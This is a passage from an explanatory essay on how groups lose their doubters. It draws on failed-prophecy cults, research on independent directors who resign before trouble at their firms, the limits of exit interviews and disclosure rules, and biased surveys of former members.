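The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' general belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly had already argued that many people in their circle held such beliefs, and that only faith in this particular prophecy would count. A commenter on the forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* doubted Kelly's charge that the psychologists knew their claims were false, since evidence that they interfered with the group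 doesn't prove they knew this. These objections do little to weaken his account of the group's collapse.

Other failed prophecies offer a better test of evaporative cooling, which predicts that a group will shrink while the average conviction of those who stay rises. Robert Balch and colleagues studied a Baha'i sect that had wrongly predicted a catastrophe, and found that its size, conviction and enthusiasm all declined. The decline in conviction contradicts evaporative cooling. Researchers who studied the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced their preaching. That is harder to interpret, because a smaller group of more devoted members might still preach less in total.

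Scholars have often cited surviving groups as evidence that faith outlasts failed prophecies. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, objects that groups that collapse leave fewer people to study, so the literature overstates how many survive. Even in the published cases, he found that groups most often ended. Researchers who study only surviving groups make much the same mistake as members who listen only to those who stayed.

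### Directors who resign

Company boards provide better data, because firms have to announce when a director leaves and anyone can look up what happened to the firm afterwards. Independent (or outside) directors see information that shareholders don't. If they leave because of problems they have seen, their firms should later do worse than others.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) found in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* that after an independent director left unexpectedly, firms had worse stock returns and operating results, made worse acquisitions, and were more likely to restate their earnings and be sued by shareholders. An earlier version of the study covered 64,105 directors at 10,513 firms from 1989 to 2004, according to Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010).

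The investment firm Alpha Architect (2017) reports that the probability of a lawsuit alleging financial fraud rose by 23.8 percent after a director's surprise departure, but did not rise after an expected one. This is presumably a relative increase, so a 2 percent risk would become about 2.5 percent. At that rate, an investor who took each surprise departure as a sign of fraud would nearly always be wrong. The average includes directors who left because they were ill or busy, so the increase is probably larger for those who left over doubts.

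Losing a good director might itself harm a firm, which could explain the pattern even if the directors had no foreknowledge. To check this, the three economists looked at firms whose independent directors had died. A death also removes a director, but it doesn't depend on what the director knew about the firm's future. According to a digest by the CFA Institute (2017), these firms had no more trouble than usual afterwards. Deaths are much rarer than resignations, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the most likely explanation is that many directors resigned because they saw trouble coming.

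The members who leave tend to be the most valuable ones, as Hirschman feared. Bar-Hava and colleagues found that directors were more likely to resign if they had stronger reputations and if their firms were about to perform poorly. Respected directors have more to lose from a scandal and can more easily find another board.

Most important for the rest of the group, directors often hide why they resign, as Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*. An earlier version of the paper suggests they do so because openly blaming the firm might reduce the value of the shares they still hold, damage their business relationships and make other boards wary of inviting them.

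Shareholders partly recognise that a director's quiet departure may be a sign of trouble. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that share prices tended to fall when firms announced surprise departures. But the remaining directors need to know whether the departing director was worried about the accounts, the chief executive or a merger, and they can't learn that from a fall in the share price.

### Were the doubters right?

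A group that loses its doubters doesn't necessarily lose anything useful, since the people who leave may know less than those who stay. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* is based on interviews with 22 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. All of them doubted that advanced AI posed as great a risk to humanity's survival as the movement tended to think. Some had well-reasoned arguments, but others relied on points that the interviewer thought had already been convincingly refuted, and had stopped looking before they found the reply.

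This supports the idea that some doubters are less informed. But it relies on someone's judgment that the replies were convincing, and under Trammell's filter most people who knew a reply would find it convincing, whether or not it was sound. The 22 were also still in the movement, so they may have differed from those who had left.

Later events are a safer test of the doubters than insiders' opinions of their arguments. The directors do well on this test, since their firms did have more trouble. A project team could run a similar test by having every member write down the chance of meeting each deadline, keeping the forecasts of anyone who resigned, and scoring all the forecasts after the deadlines. If the leavers' forecasts were less accurate than the others', the team could stop worrying about having lost them.

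The other innocent explanation is that the stayers changed their minds. A group whose plan is going well should become more confident. A manager can find out how much of a rise in confidence comes from persuasion by comparing the stayers' answers with their own earlier ones. Suppose average confidence was 70 percent last year among 100 members and is 85 percent this year among the 80 who remain. If those 80 averaged 77.5 percent last year, departures account for half of the 15-point rise and changes of mind for the other half.

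This comparison requires a record of who gave which answer, which could frighten doubters into hiding their views. An outside firm could hold the names and give the manager only the averages. Even then, the manager can't tell from these whether those who stayed changed their minds because of better evidence or because the people who used to argue with them had left.

### Finding out why people left

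Employers most often try to recover the missing information through exit interviews. A person who is leaving no longer has to worry about her boss's opinion at the next pay review, but she still needs a reference and may want to work with her colleagues again. She also gains nothing if the firm improves, so it is easier to give a polite excuse, such as a better salary elsewhere.

In a study published in 1985, Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso tested how far the reasons people give when they leave an employer can be trusted by comparing them with the reasons the same people gave 18 months later. When they left, 38 percent blamed pay and benefits and 4 percent blamed their supervisors. Eighteen months later, 12 percent blamed pay and benefits and 24 percent blamed their supervisors.

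The later answers are probably more candid, but they may not be entirely accurate. Hirschman thought that emigrants felt compelled to like their new country because they had given up a lot to leave, and that they came to see the old one as worse than ever. Former employees may come to resent an old boss for similar reasons. An employer who hears different reasons at different times should take both sets seriously and look for other evidence.

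Even a candid exit interview does no good if nobody acts on it. Everett Spain and Boris Groysberg reported in the Harvard Business Review in 2016 that about three quarters of the organisations they surveyed held exit interviews. Fewer than a third of the executives involved could name a specific action that resulted. Personnel staff often conduct the interviews, so a complaint about a design fault may never reach an engineer.

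#### Rules that make directors explain themselves

American law, like an exit interview, is meant to bring out why a company director left. A listed company must report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also give the director a chance to respond by letter and publish any letter it receives.

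*The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) argues for more resignations in open protest. A director who can't change a firm from within can warn shareholders by leaving this way, and the market's reaction may force the firm to act. In Hirschman's terms, such a director combines exit with voice.

The rule is easy to avoid, however, because it covers only disagreements that a company executive knows about. A director who kept his doubts to himself can say he is leaving to spend more time on other commitments without triggering any duty to explain. The rule is therefore least likely to apply to the directors who were most reluctant to speak while on the board.

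Companies may also interpret the rule narrowly. Thomas Perkins resigned angrily from the board of Hewlett-Packard in May 2006 over the chairwoman's handling of an investigation into leaks to the press. The company reported his resignation but not the reason, arguing that his quarrel was with her and not with the company's practices. The following year, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, found that the company should have disclosed his reasons. Perkins had made his objection clear and pressed for it to become public, so a less determined director's objection would probably have gone unnoticed.

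#### Asking former members

Groups without such rules can survey the people who have left. Former members have less to fear than current ones, and some will have had time to see whether their worries came true. But the people with the strongest grievances may be the most likely to reply. Suppose 100 people left a group, 30 of them because of doubts about its plans. If 60 percent of the doubters answer a survey and 20 percent of the others do, the group will get 18 replies from doubters and 14 from everyone else. Doubts will appear to explain 56 percent of departures, when they explain 30 percent.

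The opposite error is possible too. Former members who left quietly may have stopped caring about the group, as Hirschman thought emigrants did about the communities they left. Some may have signed severance agreements that forbid them to criticise the organisation. People who dropped out at the first of Trammell's five arguments never joined, so they won't be on any list of former members.

The leaver's closest colleagues are an easier source. Most of Milliken's interviewees who had kept quiet thought their colleagues knew about the same problem, so many remaining colleagues may already know a departed employee's objections. Her manager can ask them what worried her without asking anyone to admit to sharing the worry. This recovers only the objections she mentioned to people who still work there.
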